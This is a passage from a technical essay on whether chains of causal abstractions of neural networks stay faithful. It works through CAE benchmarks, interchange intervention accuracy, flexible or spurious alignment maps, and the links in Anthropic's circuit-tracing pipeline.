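Méloux and colleagues break the processor by holding bit 7 of the accumulator at 0. This bit is worth 128, so "load 200" now leaves 72 in the accumulator, while "load 72" still works. If every number from 0 to 255 is equally likely, half of all loads store the wrong number.

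We can work out what this fault does to a chain. Suppose that the simulators otherwise agree perfectly, that the tests consist only of such loads, and that any wrong value counts as an error of 1:

| Transistor model | Gate model | Transistors to gates | Gates to instruction set | Transistors to instruction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty | Sound | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
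| Faulty | Faulty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sound | Faulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the first three rows, the composite's error equals the sum of the links' errors. In the last row, the links' errors add up to 1, but the composite is exact because the instruction set restores the bit that the gate model lost.

The benchmark covers all the comparisons in the first two rows. It always puts the fault in the more detailed model of a pair, so it also includes a faulty gate model compared with the instruction set. That error shouldn't be added to the error between faulty transistors and sound gates, because one link uses a faulty gate model and the other a sound one, so they don't form a chain. The sum would be 1, twice the composite's error.

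Méloux and colleagues report that their Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), the average error from the previous section, distinguishes sound from broken models in every system. Across the benchmark, they expect a good measure to give at most 0.10 to a sound model and at least 0.15 to a broken one. By these cutoffs, a chain of sound links can still count as broken, because two links with errors of 0.08 may have a composite error of 0.16. This is a good reason to measure the composite directly, as they do for the processor.

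### The same registers at every level

The processor is an easy case because all three simulators output the same registers as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The value maps leave these numbers unchanged, so they can't enlarge or erase an error. The comparison discards only two bits of the status register, which Méloux and colleagues clear at every level. One is unused and the other isn't a lasting part of the processor's state. If these bits were not cleared, every instruction that affects the status register would appear to fail.

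The benchmark's chain shows only that three simulators agree on what instructions do. Transistors and gates produce the register values, but they aren't variables in the comparison, and no test sets one of them and checks what the next level predicts. Such experiments are possible. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) describes how researchers disturbed single transistors in a simulated 6502 and recorded how the voltages of the others changed within half a clock cycle. A chain that explained those effects would need value maps from transistors to gates and from gates to registers.

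Fixed value maps do have the advantage of ruling out the overly flexible maps that critiques such as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warn about. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the CAE alone doesn't rule them out, since it evaluates whatever maps the modeller supplies.

The benchmark's gas simulation involves more simplification. It follows 128 particles and computes their pressure, volume and temperature. Méloux and colleagues compare these values with two laws. The van der Waals equation corrects for the size of the particles and the attraction between them, and the ideal gas law ignores both. We can therefore treat the two laws as the middle and final models of a chain. At low density, the CAE is small for both:

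| Predicted quantity | Particles to van der Waals | Particles to ideal gas |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 0.0135 | 0.0231 |
| Volume | 0.0520 | 0.0397 |
| Temperature | 0.0435 | 0.0278 |

For volume and temperature, the composite matches the particles more closely than the middle model does. Each figure comes from only ten samples, so this may be chance, but nothing here suggests that the second simplification adds much error. As the density rises, the ideal gas law's error grows steadily, while the van der Waals error stays below 0.05 for much longer. Above a density of 0.45, both laws fail. Whether the second simplification is harmless therefore depends on the conditions in which people use the chain.

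### A transformer with a known program

One of the benchmark's systems is a neural network. Tracr is a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The program here ranks the tokens in a sequence by counting, for each token, how many others are smaller:

rankᵢ = number of positions j with tokenⱼ < tokenᵢ.

For the tokens (2, 5, 1), the ranks are (1, 2, 0). The network represents tokens and ranks as decimal numbers, and the value map rounds them to the nearest whole number, so a value of 1.3 in a rank position counts as rank 1. The map also adds 1 to each token, because the network stores tokens from 0 upwards.

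The CAE accepts the correct program and rejects one that counts larger tokens instead of smaller ones. That mistake is easy to find because, with three tokens from 1 to 5, the reversed program gets all the ranks right on only 5 of the 125 possible inputs, those where all three tokens are identical.

Rarer mistakes take more interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues test a program that gives the first token the highest rank whenever it is the smallest. If a sequence has ℓ different tokens in random order, the mistake occurs with probability 1/ℓ. They calculate that detecting it with 95% power takes about 2.5ℓ interventions, where detection means that a statistical test can tell repeated scores of the wrong program from those of the right one. Their experiments with sequences of 2 to 15 tokens follow this linear trend closely. For a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once, long sequences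 need slightly more interventions, about 3ℓ.

In a chain, the number of tests needed to expose the mistake also depends on what the earlier steps output. If an earlier step always outputs tokens in ascending order, the first token is always the smallest and one test is enough, but if the order is always descending, no amount of testing will expose the mistake.

The comparison includes only the tokens and the ranks, so it can't show how the network gets from one to the other. A transformer that sorted the tokens first and then looked up their positions would pass the same tests.

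### Six faults that ordinary runs can hide

Méloux and colleagues also build six small pairs of models, each with a fault that is hard to detect without the right intervention. In the table, lower-case letters refer to the detailed model and capitals to the simple one. "Plain CAE" means the CAE without its test of unmapped variables, which are the variables in the detailed model that the simple model leaves out. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the two models give the same output.

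| Fault | Detailed model | Simple model | Plain CAE | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden resource | Final prey population multiplied by 1 + γr | Leaves out r | Missed | Missed |
| Hidden XOR path | m = x, y = m ∨ (a ⊕ b) | M = X, Y = M | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong intermediate value | m = 2x, z = m + 3 | M = 3X, Z = ⅔M + 3 | Caught | Missed |
| False mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | M = 2X + 1, Y = 1.5M + 0.5 | Caught | Caught |
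| Unreachable value | Output on if m is above 1.5 | Output on if M is at least 1 | Caught | Caught |
| Missing mediator | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | M = 2X + 1, Y = 3X + 2 | Caught | Missed |

The full CAE catches all six. None of the measures based on ordinary outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content does so consistently.

The IIA results for the last two rows are puzzling because they are the reverse of what the usual definition implies. Copying m from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 should reveal the missing mediator, because the detailed model then gives 5 and the simple one gives 2. Interchanges should not reveal the unreachable value, because m is only ever 0 or 2 on real inputs and both thresholds treat these values alike. Either the implementation differs from that definition or somebody has swapped the two results.

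The wrong intermediate value is a fault only because the value map leaves m unchanged. If the map multiplied m by 1.5, the simple model would be exact. IIA misses the fault because it checks only the output, which is what Asiaee says most interpretability experiments can measure. But the next link in a chain may depend on the intermediate value. If that link records only whether the value is at least 6, then for x = 2 the simple model gives yes because M = 6, but the correct answer is no because m = 4 in the detailed model.

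### Testing the variables that an explanation leaves out

The hidden XOR path runs through two variables, a and b, which the simple model treats as irrelevant. The symbol ∨ means "or", and a ⊕ b is 1 if exactly one of the two is 1. Normally both are 0, so y copies m, and no intervention on x, m or y reveals the path. Setting only a to 1 makes y 1 even when m is 0, but setting both a and b to 1 has no effect, so a test that always switches them together also misses the path.

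The full CAE overwrites a and b with random values. They differ half the time, and the difference shows only if m is 0. If m is 0 in half of the runs, one run in four exposes the path, and eleven runs are enough for a 95% chance of finding it. The contrast is even clearer with the hidden resource, where the plain CAE is near 0 and the full CAE is near 1.

Random values can also make a sound model look worse. In the experiment with the unreachable value, Méloux and colleagues find that random values sometimes push the detailed model into states it would never normally reach, which raises the sound model's error. Copying values from other real runs would avoid those states, but it would miss the XOR path if a and b are 0 in every real run.

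This test checks nothing in the processor or the transformer, because Méloux and colleagues declare everything outside the compared variables "internal", which exempts it and leaves no unmapped variables to test. They name a logic circuit and a gene network as systems where the test applies, but their detailed description of the circuit also leaves no unmapped variables. The evidence for the test therefore comes mostly from the first two constructed faults.

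### Variables dropped earlier in the chain

If a chain's first link drops a and b, only a test in the network itself can find the XOR path, as with Y3 in the maximum network. But testing each link's dropped variables separately may not be enough. Suppose the network computes y = m ∨ (a ∧ b), where a ∧ b is 1 only if both are 1, and a and b are normally 0. The first link drops a and keeps b. Since a is normally 0, the middle model is simply y = m, and b has no effect in it. The second link then drops b. With m at 0, the tests give these results:

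| Where the test runs | Overwritten variables | Actual y | Predicted y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | a set to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle model | b set to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Network | a and b set to 1 | 1 | 0 |

The composite fails even though both links pass. The first link would have failed too if its test had set b to 1 while overwriting a. The full CAE sometimes does this because it combines interventions on mapped and unmapped variables. If the first link is exact under every such combination, and the second is exact whatever values its own dropped variables take, then the composite is exact whatever values both sets of dropped variables take. As with the miswired lamp, the first link's test has to include every intervention that the second link's test relies on.

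Common tests of explanations can leave this gap open. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) calls an interpretation faithful if its output stays close to that of a circuit, a part of the network that researchers have singled out for a task. This comparison can't detect influence from the rest of the network. Comparing the interpretation with the full network isn't enough either if the test changes only the parts that the interpretation keeps, as in the interchange tests that Asiaee describes for explanations built from a subset of neurons. To test the whole chain, an experimenter has to overwrite, in the original network, everything that any link has dropped together with the variables that remain, and compare the result with the final model.

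## Trained networks: what interchange intervention accuracy passes along a chain

For networks that learned their task from data, researchers mostly report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The total shortfall from perfect IIA along a chain is at most the sum of the links' shortfalls, so if the tests match, five links at 0.95 give a composite IIA of at least 0.75. This guarantee covers only the models' outputs. A link can reach a high IIA without describing how the network works, for instance because its map is too flexible or its test inputs are too similar.

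### One interchange, step by step

Each test uses a base input b, a source input s and a variable V of the algorithm. Let N(b; V ← s) be the network's output on b when the activations aligned with V take the values they have on s. Let A(b; V ← s) be the algorithm's output on b when V takes the value it has on s. Then

IIA = (number of tests in which N(b; V ← s) = A(b; V ← s)) / (number of all tests).

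Some tests set several variables at once, each from its own source input.

A standard test case is the pair-comparing task from the first section, known as hierarchical equality. Its algorithm answers yes if V1 (whether the first pair matches) equals V2 (whether the second does). The table follows one interchange intervention on V1 in the network with weights set by hand, whose first hidden layer holds the positive parts of x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, in that order:

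| Run | First hidden layer | V1 | V2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input (5, 5, 2, 7) | 0, 0, 0, 5 | True | False | No |
| Source input (3, 8, 4, 4) | 0, 5, 0, 0 | False | True | No |
| Base input with V1 from the source | 0, 5, 0, 5 | False | False | Yes |

The later layers depend on the inputs only through the first hidden layer. In the last row, this layer has the same values as on the ordinary input (3, 8, 2, 7), where both pairs differ, so the network outputs yes. The test passes because the algorithm also outputs yes.

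The trained network in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* has three hidden layers of 16 units, and each object is a list of four numbers. The network answers more than 99% of inputs correctly, but it has no units set aside for V1. The researchers look for V1 with distributed alignment search, which learns a map from a layer's activations to new coordinates. An interchange intervention maps the base and source activations to these coordinates, replaces a chosen few of the base's coordinates with the source's, and maps the result back. Training adjusts the map so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's, while the network stays fixed. The researchers then measure IIA on 10,000 new tests.

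Each pair matches in half of the inputs, so an IIA of 0.5 is no evidence that the network uses the swapped coordinates. Swapping coordinates that it ignores would leave its answer unchanged, which is correct in half of the tests. Even with an IIA of 0.95, the swap may work in only 90% of the tests that should change the answer, because all the failures could occur there.

### Adding a coarser algorithm

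We can build a chain by dropping V2 to get a coarser algorithm, which computes V1 and then compares it with the second pair in a single step. The link between the two algorithms is exact for every test that sets V1, so the composite has the same IIA as the first link on those tests.

The IIA on tests that set only V1 can be lower than the first link's overall IIA. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, a third of the tests set only V1, a third set only V2 and a third set both. If the overall IIA is 0.95 and every failure occurs when only V1 is set, the IIA on those tests is 1 − 3 × 0.05 = 0.85. The researchers also tested the coarser algorithm directly against the network, but they trained a new map for it, so their result doesn't measure this chain, which keeps the first link's map.

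If several links are imperfect, the tests have to match, as with the rounded numbers. IIA makes this fairly easy. The algorithm takes the value of V from its own run on the source input, so nobody has to translate activations. Researchers can choose a list of base inputs, source inputs and variables of the last model, and use the corresponding tests for every link. Whenever the network and the last model disagree on a test, at least two neighbouring models in the chain must disagree on it too. For n links, this gives

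1 − IIA of the composite ≤ (1 − IIA₁) + (1 − IIA₂) + … + (1 − IIAₙ).

Five links with an IIA of 0.95 each have shortfalls that add up to 0.25, so the composite's IIA is at least 0.75. It is exactly 0.75 if no two links fail on the same test.

If the five links fail independently, the share of tests they all pass is the product of their accuracies, 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. Their failures may not be independent, however. If the same inputs are difficult for every link, the failures overlap and all five links pass more of the tests. With yes-or-no answers, two failures on the same test cancel out, so independent failures would give the composite an IIA of about 0.80.

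For ten links at 0.95, the guarantee falls to 0.50. On this task, swapping coordinates that the network ignores would do just as well.

### Setting two variables at once

Many experiments set only one variable per test. That isn't enough if a later link merges variables, because an intervention on the merged variable sets all of them at once.

A contrived network for the same task stores V1 and V2 where the alignment places them and keeps a spare copy of each outside the alignment. It computes its answer from the stored values unless both differ from their copies, in which case it gives the opposite answer. On ordinary inputs the stored values always match their copies, so the network solves the task perfectly. Setting V1 alone or V2 alone also works every time.

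Now let a second link replace V1 and V2 with a single variable D, which records whether the two pairs are alike. An interchange intervention on D copies both V1 and V2 from the source. In a quarter of the tests, both values change and the network then gives the wrong answer. The composite therefore has an IIA of 0.75, although the first link scored 1 on single variables and the second link is exact.

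Mixing the tests in equal thirds, as in the experiment above, would have lowered the first link's IIA to 0.92. That reveals a problem but understates it for anyone who uses D. Ten variables give 1,023 combinations to set, so testing them all soon becomes impractical. The combinations that matter are the groups of variables that the later links merge.

### Where an explanation holds

An average also doesn't show which inputs cause the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for groups of inputs on which an explanation is almost always right. They count a pair of inputs as consistent if interchange interventions work in both directions for every variable, though they still set one variable at a time.

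They first keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, then find an alignment by any standard search. Next they draw a graph with a point for each input and a line between each consistent pair. They search greedily for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

In the first of their three tasks, a small language model (GPT-2 small) learned to evaluate

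(o1 and o2) or o3,

where o1, o2 and o3 are comparisons between tokens. It reached an accuracy of 99.7%. Li and colleagues first tested a place in layer 7 for the final answer and found an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs split into two buckets, according to whether o1 and o2 were both true. When they are not, the answer is simply o3, so a place that tracks only o3 seems to hold the whole answer.

We can check this explanation against the score. If each comparison is true half the time, o1 and o2 are both true in a quarter of inputs. Copying only o3 gives the wrong result if o3 is false in the source and exactly one of the two inputs has both o1 and o2 true. The probability of this is ½ × 2 × ¼ × ¾, or about 0.19, so the expected IIA is 0.81, close to the measured value.

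They then added "o1 and o2" as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated o1 from o2. The resulting algorithm has the structure of the original formula. The formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3) would have given the same answers on every input.

The second task used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a language model with about two billion parameters. Each prompt describes ten people filling containers with liquids and ends with a question, such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis is that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant sentence. Only 24% of input pairs were consistent. The good bucket contained mostly questions about the first three sentences and the last one, while questions about the middle six went into the other bucket. A classifier given only the position selected inputs with an IIA of 90%. One that used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate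 network that rewrites activations as a small number of active features, reached 98%.

In the third task, Li and colleagues looked for where Llama-3.1-8B represents the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but two buckets, one of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each had an IIA of about 98%.

Those two figures are weak evidence. Copying "English" from one English-speaking city to another shouldn't change the answer, so an intervention with no effect would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the alignment collapses the languages into a few clusters. A good bucket supports an explanation only if the variable takes different values within it, as o3 does in the logic task when o1 and o2 are not both true.

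For a chain, the good regions of the links have to overlap. Comparing them requires translating the second link's region back into inputs of the network, which can change its share considerably. In the alarm example, nine of the ten values came from only nine of the hundred temperatures.

If each of two links works for 80% of the network's inputs, both work for 60% to 80% of them. An interchange intervention uses two inputs, and both links must work for each, so only 36% to 64% of input pairs are usable. Separate buckets of inputs can't simply be pooled, because swaps between buckets may fail.

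In the sentence-position example, both links may work on only a few inputs. Suppose the first link works for sentences 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a later simplification works only for sentences 6 to 10. Both then work only for sentence 10. If all ten positions are equally common, that is one input in ten and one pair in a hundred. Both inputs in every remaining pair have the same position, so copying it from one to the other no longer tests anything.

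Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable. They warn that interacting variables and accumulated error may make large good buckets hard to find.

### Maps that do the computing

So far, a high IIA has counted as evidence for an explanation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that it can be worthless if the map from activations to new coordinates may be any invertible function. In that case, one can map any algorithm for a task onto any network that meets five conditions:

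- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Since the activations differ for every input, the map can encode them so that each coordinate identifies the whole input. An interchange intervention then mixes the codes of two inputs into a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. The inverse map must turn this combination back into activations, but nothing determines which ones. One can therefore choose activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer, so that the map computes the algorithm and the network only has to produce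 the output.

The proof doesn't show that anyone can learn such a map from data. To test this, the researchers used maps built from a stack of simple invertible blocks. With linear maps, IIA on the hierarchical equality task dropped in the third layer. With a stack of ten blocks, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of V1 and V2 depended on the choice of map. In untrained networks, which don't solve the task, flexible maps still reached IIA above 80%.

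The results were more extreme for language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. Flexible maps gave a perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but a map of eight blocks gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training.

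These maps are limited in what they can learn. A third algorithm for hierarchical equality stores the entire first object instead of a yes-or-no value. The theorem covers this algorithm too, but its IIA stayed near 50%. With 1,000 training examples, the map reached more than 99% on those examples. With 1,280,000 examples, it didn't get above 55%, probably because it lacked the capacity for such a complicated function.

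Testing on new inputs also helps. The map for the language model failed when the researchers used different names for training and testing. The earlier high scores came from held-out sentences with familiar names, so a held-out test has to differ from the training data in a way that matters.

Another response is to allow only linear maps. With these, IIA rose roughly in step with the language model's ability to do the task, which seems more sensible than a perfect score before training. But the researchers could not give a formal reason for preferring linear maps, and networks may represent some variables nonlinearly. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task.

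Any limit on complexity has to apply to a chain's composite map, because limiting the map of each link isn't enough. Geiger and colleagues prove that rewriting a model in new variables without losing information is always an exact transformation, so each of the eight blocks can serve as an exact link with a simple map. A ninth link then only has to read the algorithm's variable from the new coordinates. In an untrained language model, the first eight links would have no error and the ninth would have a nearly perfect IIA, but the composite would contain the same flexible map as before and would explain nothing.

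### Linking unrelated directions

Linear maps avoid this problem, because composing them always gives another linear map. But *Parasite Features* shows that even a linear map can make a network appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. The map combines two directions in activation space, one that separates the inputs by some property and one that changes the output. An interchange intervention reads a difference along the first direction and writes it along the second, even if the network never connects them.

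For a swap of one coordinate under a linear map, the new activations are

base + (r · (source − base)) w,

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction in which it writes. The map is invertible as long as r · w = 1 and the other coordinates are chosen suitably.

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers, and one layer has two activations, c and t. c is 1 if the ones digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but nothing later in the network uses it. t is normally 0. Raising t above 1 adds 10 to the answer, and lowering it below −1 subtracts 10.

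Let r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The base input 27 + 64 has a carry, so its activations are (1, 0) and its answer is 91. The source input 18 + 11 has no carry, so its activations are (−1, 0). The intervention gives

(1, 0) − 2 × (1, 1) = (−1, −2),

which lowers the answer to 81. This is exactly what an algorithm with a carry variable predicts when the carry disappears. If both inputs have a carry, or neither does, nothing changes. The test passes for every pair although the network ignores c.

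A rotation has less freedom because it must read and write in the same direction, so r = w. In this example it can shift t by at most 1, which isn't quite enough, but it would succeed if the threshold were 0.5 instead of 1. *Parasite Features* proves that an invertible linear map can produce the effect if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

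The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was enough to find an apparent carry variable that rotations alone had not found. Three further results suggest that it was spurious:

- Removing the two coordinates from layer 20 lowered the model's accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%.
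- The researchers could also train the map so that the carry changed the answer by any amount from 1 to 9 instead of 10. Every version had an accuracy of at least 96.6%.
- The direction that separated inputs with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer.

The first result isn't conclusive on its own, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The second is stronger, since nobody thinks the model has a separate mechanism for adding 7 whenever there is a carry. The model may still represent the real carry elsewhere, perhaps in a nonlinear way.

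Two other experiments used variables that were implausible from the start. In Pythia-1b, the researchers made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. In Llama-3.1-8B, they made the topic of a review, entertainment or food, control whether the model called it positive or negative. On average, the intervention made the intended label about 37 times as probable relative to the other one. The test sentences used nouns and adjectives that didn't occur in training, but this didn't expose the flexible map the way new vocabulary had exposed the one for names.

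A better check is to see where ordinary inputs lie before any intervention. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. In the spurious cases, the property of the input and the effect on the output lie along different directions.

Researchers disagree about how much such directions matter. In an earlier debate over similar effects, some argued that an intervention isn't necessarily misleading just because it uses directions that later layers normally ignore. *Parasite Features* accepts that point but objects that the intervention joins two things that the network processes separately.

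Checking a later link can't reveal the problem. In an algorithm for addition, the carry variable both records the carry and changes the tens digit, so a simplification of that algorithm may be exact. The composite then has the same high interchange intervention accuracy as the first link and gives the same false account of the network.

Chains also make it harder to enforce a rule that allows only rotations. Every invertible linear map is a rotation, followed by a rescaling of each coordinate and another rotation, if reflections count as rotations, so three links could each apply one of these steps. The rescaling might look like a harmless change of units, but the composite could be the map that joins two unrelated directions.

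### When the inputs always agree

A simple map can also mislead if the test inputs are too similar. Suppose a network has two inputs, X1 and X2. A hidden unit H copies X1, and the output Y copies H, so X2 has no effect. But X1 and X2 are equal in every test.

Someone proposes an algorithm in which an input A determines B, and B determines the output C. They align A with X2, B with H and C with Y. On the input (0, 0), setting H to 1 in the network makes the output 1, and so does setting B to 1 in the algorithm. The outputs also match under every other interchange intervention, so the IIA is 1. Yet the algorithm has the wrong input as the cause. On the input (1, 0), the network returns 1 while the algorithm returns 0.

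Requiring X1 to equal X2 prevents the algorithm from making wrong predictions, but even when the condition holds, X2 doesn't produce the output. One could still accept the algorithm with this condition, since explanations often hold only for typical inputs and it would be unreasonable to demand more of every one. But the alignment would fail as a constructive abstraction if the experimenter could set X2 alone. The mistake goes unnoticed for the same reason as the miswired lamp.

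More held-out tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The experimenter needs at least one input on which X1 and X2 differ, even if such inputs are rare in practice.

The condition that X1 equals X2 is easy to lose in a chain. The algorithm's only input is A, and its tests include both possible values, so they look complete to somebody who wants to simplify the algorithm further. That person can drop B and keep a model in which C copies A, and this link is exact for every value of A. But if all four combinations of X1 and X2 are equally common, the final model predicts the network's output correctly only half the time. The condition can't be stated in terms of A, so whoever builds the first link has to pass it on separately.

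## A language model explained in several steps: from network to sparse features to a verbal account

Anthropic's circuit tracing method produces short, readable accounts of how a language model works. One such account is that the model identifies which state Dallas is in and then names that state's capital. Researchers get from the network to this account in five steps. They replace the network's neurons with more readable units, fit the result to a single prompt, prune the graph of influences between the units, group the units that remain, and describe the groups in words.

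*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and measures it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The scores for the separate links can't be combined into a score for the whole chain, so the evidence for the final accounts comes from experiments that intervene in the original network.

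### Features in place of neurons

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers process the information at each token. Individual MLP neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things.

The replacement model keeps the attention layers but swaps the MLP neurons for features. These are trained units that are inactive most of the time and often respond to one recognisable concept. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the network's state at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of layer ℓ is

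ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ,

where a(k) lists the activations of the features that read from layer k, and the matrix D(k→ℓ) turns them into contributions to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared difference from the real MLP outputs, plus a penalty for active features.

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Haiku has 30 million features, with 235 active on average, and an error of 21.7%. When the replacement model runs on its own, each layer works with the imperfect outputs of the layers before it, so errors can build up. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts came from ordinary text, but only from places where the original predicted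 the right token with less than 80% confidence. This excludes easy tokens, so agreement on all text may well be higher. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, nonetheless gives about 50%.

Results can look better in other kinds of network. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of an image generator with transcoders and found that the generator still produced qualitatively the same images on 512 prompts. But both checks examine only the outputs, so they can't show that the replacement produces them in the same way as the original.

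A cross-layer feature can hide steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer shows a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version collapses them into features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but if the original network amplifies the signal step by step, an intervention halfway along the path has no counterpart in the replacement.

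### An exact match on one prompt

The second link removes the mismatch for a single prompt. Researchers run the original network on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the denominators it uses to normalise activations, and fix both at the recorded values. They also add an error term at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction. The resulting local replacement model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the network on that prompt.

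The local model is guaranteed to match the network on the original prompt, however bad the features are. Suppose an MLP computes x² and the features reconstruct it as 2x. On a prompt where x is 3, the network gives 9 and the features give 6, so the error term is 3. The local model computes 2x + 3, which is right for this prompt. Even with no features, the local model would match on this prompt, because the error term would be 9. But if an intervention raises x to 4, the network gives 16 and the local model with features gives 11.

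So the second link has no error as long as nobody intervenes. To test what happens when someone does, Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both models at single token positions and compared how later activations changed. One layer after the perturbation, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. At 0.8, even the best rescaling of one change leaves 36% of the squared size of the other unexplained. Over further layers, the directions drifted apart and the sizes could become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed denominators cause much of the error in size.

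These tests also held the original network's attention patterns fixed, so they couldn't detect effects that depend on changes in what the network attends to. Such effects are sometimes the main part of the computation. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. Presumably it did so because the word followed "Aunt". A later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's site for this research, adds attention to the graphs.

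### Pruning the graph

The researchers draw the local replacement model as an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The strength of an edge from feature s to feature t is the activation of s times the weight from s to t. The strengths of all the edges into a feature add up to its input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning algorithm first keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for roughly 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

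Two scores describe how much of the graph consists of features instead of error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that starts from the prompt's tokens. The completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit if most of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms. After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors too. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

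| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Newer transcoders do somewhat better than older designs. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), the best transcoder has a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 on 100 prompts, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for a design that treats each layer separately.

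Researchers calculate both scores from the graph's edges, without intervening in the network, so a completeness score of 0.70 doesn't mean that the pruned graph makes the right prediction 70% of the time. The calculation uses absolute values, so two effects of +5 and −5 count as an influence of 10 even though they cancel out.

Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's influences with the original network. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and recorded how much the later features changed. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the graph's influences. This tests the composite from the network to the graph directly, without checking the intermediate models. But the correlation compares only rankings, and the researchers ignored the signs of the effects, so a graph with every sign reversed and every effect ten times too large would have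 got the same result.

### Groups and labels without a score

People then sort the remaining features into groups called supernodes. In the acronym example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, so the researchers treat the three features as one unit. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this work, but in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), human experts still derive the final circuit.

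Grouping features merges variables. When the researchers then report a group's total activation, they also merge values, and the total can hide important differences, as total cholesterol did.

Ameisen and colleagues leave readers to judge whether the groups are coherent instead of measuring it. They also chose not to measure whether the final diagrams are enough to produce the behaviour, because the diagrams omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features that only register that a prompt is about maths.

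This last selection can lose much of what a circuit explains, as it did with an earlier method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that circuits of roughly 100 features explained most of a small language model's behaviour on subject-verb agreement. The researchers interpreted smaller circuits, which had a faithfulness of only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means that the circuit does the task as well as the whole model.

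The final description in words has no score either. Language models can grade how well a label fits a single feature, and these grades improve with larger transcoders. But they don't measure whether an explanation of how several groups of features work together is correct. The labels can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one feature represented sums that end in 5, but it turned out to respond to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. They also wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so the label "say 'during'" would be too general for any single feature.

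### Whether the links join up

The scores could be combined only if neighbouring links shared a middle model. The 50% agreement was measured on the replacement model running on its own, but the graphs describe the local version, which researchers build from the original network for each prompt. The 50% figure therefore doesn't measure the error of any link leading to the graphs, and doesn't by itself discredit them. The agreement and perturbation figures also come from the 18-layer model, while most of the verbal accounts concern Haiku, whose transcoder has nearly twice the reconstruction error.

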